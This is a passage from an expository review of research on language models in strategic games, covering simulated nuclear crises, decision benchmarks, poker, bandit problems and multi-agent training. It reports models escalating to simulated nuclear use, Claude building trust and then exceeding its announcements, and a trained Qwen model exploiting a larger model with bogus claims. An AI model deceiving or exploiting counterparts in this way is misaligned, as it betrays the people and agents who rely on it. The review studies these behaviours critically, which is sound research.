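The side that chose the higher value generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces.

In 95% of the games, at least one side took an action valued at 450 or more, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In 76%, at least one side reached 850. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options with negative values, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest option they chose was returning to the start line, which made up 45 choices (7%).

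The 95% figure that made headlines is the share of games with at least one choice worth 450 or more, not the share of choices at that level. An average game had about 16 turns, and so about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 10% chance of being worth 450 or more, then 1 − 0.9³¹, or 96% of games, would include at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique of the study, notes that even the most aggressive model took actions at this level at most 11% of the time. The count also includes the options worth 850 and 950, which are threats, so some of what Payne calls nuclear use may not have involved using a weapon.

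### Did nuclear threats work?

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone and usually provoked counter-escalation. Payne reports several rates for how often a rival backed down, but they measure different things.

| What one side did | Cases | Rival de-escalated afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear-level action, including announcements and deployments | 268 | 25% |
| An action worth 450 or more, according to the main text | Not stated | 18% |
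| An action worth 450 or more, according to a table in the appendix | 28 | 14% |
| An explicit threat of the form "if you do this, I will do that" | 285 | 27% |

The second and third rows have the same threshold, and Payne doesn't explain why they differ. If both rest on 28 cases, they differ by one case, since 5 out of 28 is 18% and 4 out of 28 is 14%. In an article for King's College London, Payne gives 25% as the rate after tactical nuclear use, but in the study that figure covers all nuclear-level actions. News coverage such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) also gave it as the rate after tactical nuclear use.

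These rates come closer to measuring compellence, or forcing a rival to retreat, but none of them measures deterrence. Payne's method counts a threat as a failure unless the rival steps down. If a rival is about to launch a nuclear strike, receives a threat and continues its conventional attack instead, the threat has worked, but the method records a failure. The 73% failure rate for explicit threats therefore includes rivals that stayed where they were. Payne also doesn't report how often rivals stepped down when nobody had threatened them, so the rates have no baseline. Replaying the same turn with and without the threat would measure its effect.

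The design left little room for threats to work in the way Schelling described. According to the detailed account of the procedure, a model saw its rival's announcement only on the next turn, together with the action the rival had already taken. (Elsewhere, Payne describes the announcements as communication within a turn.) A conditional threat could still influence later turns, but players had no way to bind themselves to carry it out, as the incumbent does by posting a bond. The game therefore hardly tested whether models can make a commitment, though it did test how they manage a reputation.

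The models' next moves after a threat barely reflected how often the rival making it followed through. GPT-5.2 made 241 explicit threats and often failed to act on them, while Claude made 34 and followed through more often. Rivals wrote that only credible threats matter and scorned GPT-5.2's empty ones, yet they de-escalated after 27% of its threats, compared with 29% of Claude's. Claude's 34 threats are a small sample, and the two models may have made their threats in different circumstances. Over whole games, though, rivals did exploit GPT-5.2's restraint, which suggests that its reputation had some effect.

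### The rules of the game

Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that the models refused to concede anything, and suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving way. But under the rules, a concession lost territory whenever the rival chose a less conciliatory move, and brought nothing in return. A nuclear attack on the rival's cities could win the game, because it ended in mutual destruction only if both sides attacked on the same turn. In one game between two copies of Claude, the copy that was losing by 3.95 points won on the turn when it threatened to destroy cities and the other made a lesser threat.

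These rules gave players little reason to concede, but they don't fully explain why the models avoided even the mildest concession. Against a rival launching a full-scale assault, worth 80 points, a symbolic gesture would have created a gap of 85 points, only 5 more than returning to the start line, which models did 45 times. Perhaps the models reacted to the word "concession", or to scenarios that warned of allies defecting if a leader backed down. Returning all forces to their original positions would also count as a large concession in many real crises, so the claim that the models never gave way depends partly on how Payne labeled the options.

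Random accidents also pushed the results upward. When a model chose an action worth 125 or more, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more severe one, up to three rungs higher. A model that chose a nuclear threat worth 350 could end up carrying out a nuclear campaign worth 725. The 46 accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower rung, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

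Accidents also complicate Payne's evidence of deception. In a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 threatened more than it carried out on turn 18, then struck on turn 19. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for bluffing. But on turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose exactly the action it had announced, which was worth 725. An accident then turned that action into all-out war, so the recorded action differed from the announced one.

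When a move was an accident, only the player that made it knew. No model ever told its rival that a move had been unintended, even though the prompts raised the possibility. Admitting an accident might not have helped, since the rival could have dismissed the admission as a trick. Models also tended to treat a rival's accidents as signs of its character. Jervis described this kind of error, and the models had good reason to avoid it, because their own accidents showed them that the game produced moves nobody had chosen.

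### Why did GPT-5.2 change?

The most striking result is how much a deadline changed GPT-5.2's play. It lost all four of its matches against the other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. It took actions worth 450 or more in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of its games without one, including games against itself.

Payne suggests that post-training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the pressure of a deadline could overcome. But the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. Without a deadline, the models faced a test of alliance leadership or a shift in power between two states. With a deadline, they faced a race for minerals, a standoff, a plot to overthrow the government or an expected nuclear attack. In the last of these, the models were told that hesitation meant annihilation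 and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Any of these differences could have changed GPT-5.2's behavior even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He mentions earlier rounds without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 held back even when told to expect an attack. That would point to the deadline as the cause, but the 21 games don't include such a round.

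A deadline also gives a losing player good reason to escalate under these rules. If it holds back on the last turn it will lose, and its rival will have no later turn in which to retaliate. GPT-5.2 gave this reason in the race for minerals, writing on the final turn that "there is no future turn to recover". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. The same backward reasoning leads players to defect in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. It shows that GPT-5.2 understood its position in the game, though it could have worked this out from the rules alone.

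GPT-5.2's rivals often failed to apply the same reasoning to it. In one standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on its nuclear threats, but that "desperation may override those constraints". Claude still based its forecast on GPT-5.2's past behavior and predicted a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, rated 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities, a move rated 850, and won.

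One wrong forecast doesn't prove that a model failed to use relevant knowledge. The models had to name a single action, so a model that gave a drastic escalation a 30% chance might still name a milder move as the most likely. Probabilities for several actions would have been more informative. But the errors formed a pattern. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points with almost no overall bias, but when Claude underestimated a rival, it did so by an average of 172 points.

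### Understanding or imitation?

Payne argues that the models spontaneously reasoned about credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity, and that their behavior supports the ideas of Schelling, Kahn and Jervis. The models wrote fluently about these ideas, but the prompts supplied many of them. The prompts mentioned "escalation control" and an "action rung", and required each model to rate its rival's credibility on every turn. In the alliance scenario, the prompt included a warning that backing down would damage the leader's credibility. Payne counts reasoning about windows of opportunity in all the power-shift games as support for theories of rising powers, but in one of them Claude's explanation cited the scenario's explicit statement that the opportunity might not come again.

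The prompts also gave the leaders personalities. Premier Beta was cunning, dramatic and "known for unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing". Gemini, playing this leader, called its unpredictability a tool, which Payne connects with Schelling's argument that seeming irrational can be useful. But Gemini may just have been playing the part the prompt gave it. A reader of Payne's published code also found an instruction that nuclear options "require careful consideration but could be important strategic tools" when vital interests were at stake.

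However, the scripts can't explain the differences between models. Each model played both leaders, yet Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none. In the alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, while Claude and Gemini were threatening each other's cities within 16 turns.

Claude's behavior is the best evidence of something more than imitation. Its less aggressive moves matched its announcements 84% of the time, while its more aggressive moves went beyond them 60% to 70% of the time. Payne reads this as a plan to build trust when little was at stake and exploit it later. Claude once wrote that a "dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation", referring to its rival's expectation of restraint.

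Part of this pattern comes from the spacing of the scale. Payne's overall measure of consistency counts an action as a match if its value is within 50 points of the announcement. The lower rungs are close together, so a model that announced limited sanctions (20) and then launched air strikes (60) would count as consistent. Nuclear rungs are mostly 75 to 150 points apart, so missing by one rung usually counts as a mismatch. Accidents, which affected only actions worth 125 or more, added to the gap, but they were too rare to explain all of it, and Claude hardly ever did less than it had announced at these levels. So Claude probably did tend to exceed its announcements once a crisis became serious, but its honesty at the start is much less certain.

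Claude also used Jervis's theory to justify opposite choices. When told to expect a nuclear attack from Gemini, it doubted the intelligence reports, wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. It eventually won. In a game against a copy of itself, it recognized a dangerous spiral and then chose a nuclear campaign scored at 725 because backing down would look weak. Either choice could be right, depending on the opponent. The theory doesn't determine which, and neither explanation shows that Claude could reliably tell a frightened opponent from an aggressive one.

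In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), wargame researchers Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie say they think the models' aggression comes from what they have read. They point out that the classic works of nuclear strategy explore threats and resolve at length, while less has been written on ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and records of these rarely enter a training corpus. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should now write more about restraint, partly for the benefit of language models.

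Some evidence suggests that associations in text affect what models recommend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) explores whether a language's cultural associations can strengthen restraint, and finds that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A model that calculated the best move from the strategic situation should reach the same answer in both languages. But post-training may also work differently in the two languages, so the result doesn't show that Japanese writing about nuclear war is the cause.

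As in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, models trained on much the same text played very differently, so the skewed literature can't fully explain their play. The best interpretation of Payne's games is that the models combined imitation with some real reasoning. They took much of their vocabulary from the prompts and the literature, but they also worked out consequences of the rules, as GPT-5.2 did on its last turn. The study can't show how much the theory contributed to their moves.

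Researchers could help answer that question by adapting the altered prisoner's dilemma. They could keep the nuclear story, the leaders and the escalation ladder, but change the rule so that the more restrained side gained territory. Models that kept escalating after seeing the results would be following the story rather than the rule. A second test could keep Payne's original rule but drop the story, to show whether models need it, just as an abstract pricing game would show whether they need business maxims.

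### Scenarios without right answers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a simpler format to study many more decisions. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and acquiring nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country making the decision and added sentences that increased the pressure on it. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

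In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model, acting as an adviser, can recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Gemini recommended a nuclear threat. Its stated reason was that a first strike would be disproportionate, while a conventional response might not convey how serious the attack was.

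Across the escalation scenarios, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up from 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu AI's GLM) of a model's answers, and nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did. These rates are well below those in the most aggressive play in Payne's games, where roughly one action in ten was at 450 or above. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Jensen and colleagues asked for one piece of advice, while Payne's models faced a rival over many turns under rules that rewarded the higher rung.

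A model's behavior in a crisis didn't predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more often than any other model, but advised against cooperating on arms control in 69%. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. It would therefore be misleading to call a model a hawk or a dove based only on crisis simulations.

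The researchers marked no answer as correct, because experts disagree about such decisions, and they collected no human answers for comparison. A nuclear threat might also prevent a war or start one, depending on the scenario. The results therefore can't show that 8% is better than 23%, or that either model is too aggressive.

All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. This doesn't mean the models answered at random, because a model that gave its most common answer to each prompt 85% of the time would give that answer all five times on only 44% of prompts (0.85⁵). The same model would give it at least four times on 84% of prompts, but in the experiment at least four answers agreed on only 67%. The models' answers were therefore steady on some prompts and much less so on others.

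Disagreement among a model's answers can be harmless when the choice is between two conventional responses of similar merit. It is more worrying when the choice is between nuclear and non-nuclear action, and the five answers included both on 24% of escalation prompts, or 42% for DeepSeek. A government that asked once and was advised to make a nuclear threat would not know that the model might have recommended a non-nuclear response if asked again. But consistency doesn't guarantee good judgment. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

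The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. These differences could come from stereotypes learned from news coverage or from knowledge of doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of explanations, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. This shows that the models used declarative knowledge in their decisions, but not whether those decisions were good.

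Some of the added sentences said both that the country's survival was at stake and that advisers favored a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences significantly raised the rate of nuclear answers for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. Responding to the first claim may be sensible because it is relevant to the decision, while the second only reports the advisers' opinion. The two claims always appeared together, so it is unclear which one changed the answers. Most models gave similar answers whether the sentence mentioned a strategic strike or a smaller tactical one, although Payne's models appeared to treat the line between the two as a firebreak.

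The multiple-choice format left out some answers that models would have preferred. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. They mostly proposed combining options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve. All 14 such answers on arms control proposed conditional cooperation, so models may have seemed hostile to arms control partly because they had to choose between cooperating and refusing.

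A benchmark could test strategic understanding by presenting pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact whose effect theory clearly predicts. It would not need to decide which answer is best in each scenario. For example, the second scenario might add that carrying out a threat would destroy the country that made it, which should make the threat less credible. A model that understood credible threats would rely on this one less in the second scenario, however willing it was to use it in the first. The existing scenarios don't suit this test because they vary the country and the pressure, which affect too many things at once.

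### How do people play?

Nobody can tell from Payne's games whether the models were unusually aggressive, because no people played under the same rules. Human players don't risk real cities either, and Panda and Reddie mention anecdotal evidence that wargames, like governments' public statements, overstate how willing leaders are to use nuclear weapons. Other researchers have compared models with people in less extreme crises.

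Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students had received in four training exercises. The models included ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3. The exercises concerned the Arctic, the Middle East, a crisis over Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. Each group or model represented a country or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round.

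In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17% to 33% of the time, and the second-round results are close to chance. Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people begin with similar rules of thumb but update them differently as a crisis develops.

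The decline also has a simpler explanation. The wildfire exercise had the highest agreement between models and people, but it lasted only one round. Its absence would lower the second-round average even if the models matched the students as well as before in the other exercises. The researchers also don't report how often two groups of students given the same role would have agreed. If that figure were only 30%, a model that agreed with the students 30% of the time would match them as often as another group of students would.

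Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students escalated moderately, while Claude and Gemini were among the models that escalated most. The models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little reasoning about how to defeat an opponent. In Payne's study, the models, including an earlier Claude, wrote constantly about resolve and exploiting weakness. The language a model uses to explain its strategy therefore depends heavily on the exercise, and a model can explain a more forceful action in cooperative terms.

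The students were also still learning, so their choices are a benchmark for ordinary human behavior rather than good strategy. The 107 experts in the 2024 wargame were a better comparison group, but the models they faced are now several generations old, and their scenario had no nuclear options. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares the actions of eight models with a database of what states did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. The leaders of those states faced real consequences, but their situations differed from the simulated one in many ways besides who made the decisions.

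Researchers could also make the simulations more realistic. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues that abstract scenarios like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. It describes work on more concrete scenarios, such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030, informed by exercises with human players. Detailed scenarios would make it harder for a model to win simply by choosing the highest level of escalation, but they would also include more familiar names and places that the model could associate with what it has read.

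## Why does knowledge fail to become action, and does practice help?

GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite in the battle of the sexes game even though it could predict that its partner would alternate, so its mistake was in how it used the prediction. In an open-weight model, researchers can look for this kind of gap between prediction and action by tracing a decision from what the model observes, to what it infers about its opponent, to the move it makes.

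Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in three games with hidden facts. In repeated games with two options, the hidden fact is how often a fixed opponent chooses each one. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, where each player holds one card from a deck of 20, it is an opponent's card. In The Chameleon, a party game, every player except the chameleon knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then the players vote on who the chameleon is. The hidden facts are the word and the chameleon's identity.

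### Reading a hidden fact from a model's activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a classifier that estimates a quantity from such a list. If h is the list, the probe computes Wh + b and converts the result into probabilities. Researchers fit the weights W and b on games where they know that quantity, then test the probe on other games. Because the probe only multiplies and adds, it can do little reasoning of its own. Sobotka and colleagues took h just before the model gave its move.

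The researchers also asked the models questions directly, such as which card an opponent was most likely to hold. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five quantities tested. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method instead of a trained probe.

A probe might succeed by doing the inference itself, so the researchers fitted the same kind of classifier to the raw record of the game. This classifier did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each option, which takes little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or at telling which of two types of opponent the model faced. The model must have worked out something about the equilibrium and the opponent's type before the probe read its internal state.

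Sobotka and colleagues call what the probe reads an "internal belief" and call the difference between this belief and the truth the "observation-belief gap". "Belief" here means only that the information is present in an easily readable form, whether or not the model uses it.

These beliefs became less accurate when the model had to combine several steps. Probes of the two larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the prompt described each type by a single strategy. When each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

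The models also became worse at revising their beliefs. Suppose one type of opponent chooses A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each time the opponent chooses A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. Someone who started at even odds should now give the second type a probability of 69%. In logarithms, the change in the odds should be

log(probability of the move for type 2 / probability of the move for type 1)

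and the same move should have the same effect in round 15 as in round 1. The researchers measured how closely the models' actual changes correlated with this rule. For internal beliefs, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games, and by the third turn of the other two. Llama's changes were about the right size at first and then too small. A model that made only half the correct change, for instance, would go from 50% to 60% instead of 69%.

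One possible cause is that the models track the proportion of A moves instead of adding up the evidence. A tenth move changes a proportion much less than a second move does, but under Bayes' rule it counts just as much. The models also retained the opponent's moves unevenly. Probes learned to recover the first and most recent moves quickly and those in the middle more slowly. The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and cheating in between, although they didn't test it.

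### From belief to move

A player with a belief about its opponent still has to work out which option would earn more on average against it.

Sobotka and colleagues made this calculation with the beliefs they had read from the models. In about 95% of the two-option games, the best reply to a model's own belief would have earned more than its actual play. They call this loss the belief-action gap. Best replies to Llama's beliefs would have captured 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy. So Llama's beliefs were good enough, and it lost points by not acting on them.

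The 95% figure is not an error rate, however. The researchers compared the best reply with the probabilities the model gave to both options, so a model that gave the better option 90% still counted as falling short. They also found that Llama closed 34.4% of the distance between choosing at random and choosing perfectly, which gives a better idea of the size of the problem. With games weighted by how much was at stake, this corresponds to putting about 67% of its probability on the better of the two options (0.5 + 0.344/2). That is still poor, and the gap remained when the researchers counted only each model's most likely answer.

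Some of the loss doesn't depend on beliefs about the opponent. In about half of these games, the random payoffs make one option better whatever the opponent does. In the published sample prompt, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so a player who chooses A has failed to compare the payoffs. The same prompt tells the model that it has already played A several times, and a text predictor may continue that pattern. In the experiments on inference, the recorded moves came from randomly chosen strategies. If the researchers used similar records when they measured payoffs, those records would have made the models look worse.

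The models also favored particular letters. When the best reply was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when the best reply was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Listing B first made no difference, so the bias was toward the letter rather than the position.

To test whether the beliefs influenced the moves, the researchers used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They pushed the activity in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent. In about 70% of trials in the two-option games, this moved the model's choices closer to the ones it made when it actually faced that opponent, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss-20b was about chance. A weak effect may mean that the belief has little influence on the model's moves, or that the probe's direction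 is only part of what the model uses to choose. The payoff comparison involves no steering, so it doesn't depend on which explanation is true.

Writing the belief into the prompt greatly changed the models' choices and reduced the letter bias, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. More information could even hurt performance. Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time when the prompt gave two possible payoff tables for the opponent and left the model to work out the strategies, but did worse when the prompt stated them, even though its activity then revealed the opponent's type more clearly. The researchers suspect that the extra strategies distracted the models.

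### Room to reason

In the two-option games, models had to answer with only a single letter. Few people could estimate an opponent's habits from 20 rounds, calculate two averages and answer correctly without time to think. The 95% figure therefore describes how models behave when they have to answer at once.

On newer models, Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that don't require access to internal activity. When GPT-5.4 mini was used without reasoning, the best reply to its own stated belief would have improved on its play in only 8.5% of games with two options, but in 28.1% of games with three.

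GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first, stated the hidden facts more accurately in nearly every game. Their updating got worse more slowly, and the letter bias mostly disappeared. They even identified the opponent's type better when its strategy depended on the color of the round, perhaps because the extra strategies gave them more clues. But the researchers report the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so we can't tell how much of the gap between belief and action remains when a strong model reasons through a larger game.

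### Errors in poker

Reasoning before acting doesn't help much if the reasoning is wrong. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of several models in Leduc Hold'em, a miniature form of poker, and Limit Texas Hold'em. The models' strongest opponent in Leduc Hold'em was CFR+, a program that approaches equilibrium by repeatedly shifting toward moves that would have done better. In Limit Texas Hold'em, the models faced a version of CFR+ based on neural networks.

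Language models showed three flaws when playing poker. They relied on rules of thumb instead of calculating. They got facts wrong, as when GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand, though that hand wins about 60% of the time. They also acted against their own reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, correctly concluded that it should fold a three and a ten, but then raised.

Only the last of these is a knowing-doing gap, and it was a fairly small problem in stronger models. GPT-4.1-mini graded 20 explanations from each model on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc Hold'em, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.85 for acting in line with its reasoning but 1.56 for getting the facts right, so its bad moves may often have come from acting on reasoning that contained factual errors.

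Lin and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen2.5-7B. They had it imitate about 5,000 expert moves with explanations, then trained it with rewards. In one version the reward depended only on the result of each game, and in another a solver (a program that computes near-equilibrium moves) rated every move. Finally, they trained the model to call a solver before acting, and named this system ToolPoker.

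| Qwen2.5-7B in Leduc Hold'em | Chips won from CFR+ in 100 games | Reasons from principles | Gets facts right | Acts on its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −68.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Imitation, then rewards for results | −103.5 | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Imitation, then a rating for every move | −34.0 | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| Consulting a solver | −3.0 | near 2 | near 2 | near 2 |

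Imitation taught the model to sound like a professional. In the second row, its score for principled reasoning doubled, but its factual accuracy stayed as poor as before and it lost more chips than it had without training. Rewarding each move worked better, though factual accuracy barely improved. The solver removed most of the losses because it supplied both the numbers and the recommended move. The combined system is useful, but the model had learned to get the right move from the solver rather than work it out itself.

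The chip counts are noisy. If a typical game moved 4 chips, luck alone would produce swings of about 40 chips over 100 games (4 × √100), although replaying each deal with the seats swapped reduces this somewhat. The difference between the solver and the untrained model is probably real, but the difference between the first two rows may be luck.

Newer models play much better. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, March 2026) reports dramatic progress by models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in two-player no-limit hold'em, a harder game. All of them were still far below the superhuman program that the benchmark uses as an opponent.

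### Four explanations

Sobotka and colleagues found the gap even though they told the models that all players, including the model itself, wanted to maximize their points. This instruction matters because a model that passes up points may just be pursuing something else if the prompt leaves the goal unclear. How a prompt describes the goal can greatly affect what models do. For example, one sentence about long-run profit changed the prices that models set.

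Post-training toward agreeable behavior could explain why friendly messages cost bargainers money, but it poorly explains a preference for the letter A, because choosing A is no more agreeable than choosing another letter. Sobotka and colleagues also tested the base versions of two smaller Qwen3 models and found that in these models as well, hidden facts could usually be read more accurately from internal activity than from answers. So post-training isn't the main cause of that difference. The researchers didn't compare how well base and aligned models turned beliefs into moves. Base models are better at forecasting people, but that doesn't show that they act better on their forecasts. A direct test would give both versions the same games, some in which the kind move is best and some in which it isn't. An agreeable model would make the kind move in both, whereas a model that calculates poorly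 would sometimes be too kind and sometimes not kind enough.

If a model loses because it tracks long histories poorly, the best reply to its belief about the opponent should also do badly. In the two-option games, that reply did almost as well as playing with full knowledge, so memory can't have been the main problem there. Memory may matter more in a long negotiation, where the opponent doesn't follow a fixed strategy and forgetting one concession can lead to the wrong offer.

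The remaining explanation is a lack of practice. A model may have read thousands of accounts of a game without ever having to choose a move and face the consequences. The closest test is a pilot study for *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026), which trained a model on posts from Two Plus Two, a large poker forum. The model learned to write about ranges, blockers and pot odds, but it didn't reliably use these ideas to make decisions close to a solver's. This fits Ryle's example of the soldier who endorses Clausewitz's principles but can't apply them. But the evidence is weak because the researchers judged the model informally and forum posts contain plenty of bad advice.

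*PokerSkill* (2026), by contrast, describes a system that gives a language model written, rule-based poker skills, without further training or a solver. The system performed within the range of solver-based systems against a leading benchmark program. So a capable model can turn text into good play if someone has organized the text as a procedure and put it in the prompt, much as feedback from the MERIT formula helped bargainers. The model didn't need practice at poker in this case, although it had presumably had a lot of practice at following instructions.

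These results suggest that "missing practice" covers two problems. A model may lack a skill, or it may have the skill but not use it unless prompted. A written procedure can fix the second problem but not the first. If training by reward helps a model in games where a good procedure doesn't, the model probably lacked the skill.

### Pressing familiar buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied a problem simple enough to separate knowing from doing. A player faces several buttons with different average rewards and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. (Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine.) The player has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that may be better. A standard algorithm, UCB, gives each button a value such as

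average reward so far + c√(ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses, n is the number for this button, and c sets how much to explore. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a button becomes familiar and is infinite for one that nobody has pressed, so the algorithm tries every button before it settles on any.

The researchers asked Google's open-weight model Gemma2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The study's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) The instructions were explicit, so an unclear goal can't explain this either.

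The model was especially unlikely to try new options. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the 27B model tried about 65% of the buttons, and Gemma2 2B, the smallest version, tried 40%. When the researchers made the players press every button once at the start, the 27B model came close to the algorithm's performance. It could use evidence fairly well but gathered too little on its own. A negotiator with the same habit would repeat an offer that had worked tolerably and not find out what else the other side would accept.

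When one button appeared often in the record of earlier presses, the 2B model pressed it again up to 96% of the time, even if it earned a low reward. The 27B model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues attribute this copying to pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing a pattern whether or not the pattern is a good one to follow.

The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B models with rewards. The models wrote out their reasoning and chose buttons for points, and an algorithm reinforced the reasoning and choices that earned more. Both models' results improved. The 2B model went from trying about 40% of the buttons to about half, and to 70% when the researchers added a point for each new button. Practice therefore helped, but more so when it explicitly rewarded exploring. The researchers had measured the gap between working out the right button and pressing it in the 27B model,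 which they didn't train, so these results don't directly show how much of that gap practice would close.

Practice helped in tic-tac-toe too. Before training, the 2B model lost almost every game to a strong search program, averaging −0.95 on a scale where a loss is −1 and a draw is 0. After training, it averaged a draw. But the researchers tested the model against the kinds of opponents it had trained on, and it needed a list of the legal moves to do well.

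Two other changes helped. Doubling the space for written reasoning during reward training, from 256 to 512 tokens, brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. A model trained to imitate 32,000 games played by the UCB algorithm did about as well as the algorithm itself, without any trial and error of its own. Like the written traces of breadth-first search, these records could replace practice because they showed the expert's decision at every step.

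### What reward training teaches

The button game has only one player. When a second player is also learning, training each for its own reward can leave both worse off. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) showed this with several open-weight models in three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its options labeled A and B to hide which game it was.

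Another game, Trust-and-Split, has two players divide 10 coins in each round. The player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. Each sees only its own hand, so they exchange messages before asking for a number of coins. If they ask for more than 10 in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

If both players ask for all 10 coins, each gets 5, which earns one player 50 points and the other 5, for a total of 55. If the player who values the coins less asks for none, the other takes all 10 and the total is 100. Over many rounds, each player values the coins more half the time, so greedy players average 27.5 points each per round and cooperative players average 50.

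Training each player to maximize its own points led to greedy play in every game and model family the researchers tried. In Trust-and-Split, agents honestly told each other what hands they held but then asked for all the coins, earning 27.5 points. The training algorithm treats the other player's behavior as fixed, and against a fixed partner, asking for more coins always earns more points. The algorithm doesn't account for the partner also learning to ask for more.

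Greedy play did work against models that weren't learning. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that it deserved more coins because scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single training run, another agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, also at low effort. The small Qwen model had learned to exploit a real weakness, but against a copy of itself, the same training had left it with just over half of what cooperation would have earned.

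Piche and colleagues corrected the training with a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is how much better a move turned out than the player's average result in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the player's own advantage, A. The new method uses, in simplified form,

A + β × B × S

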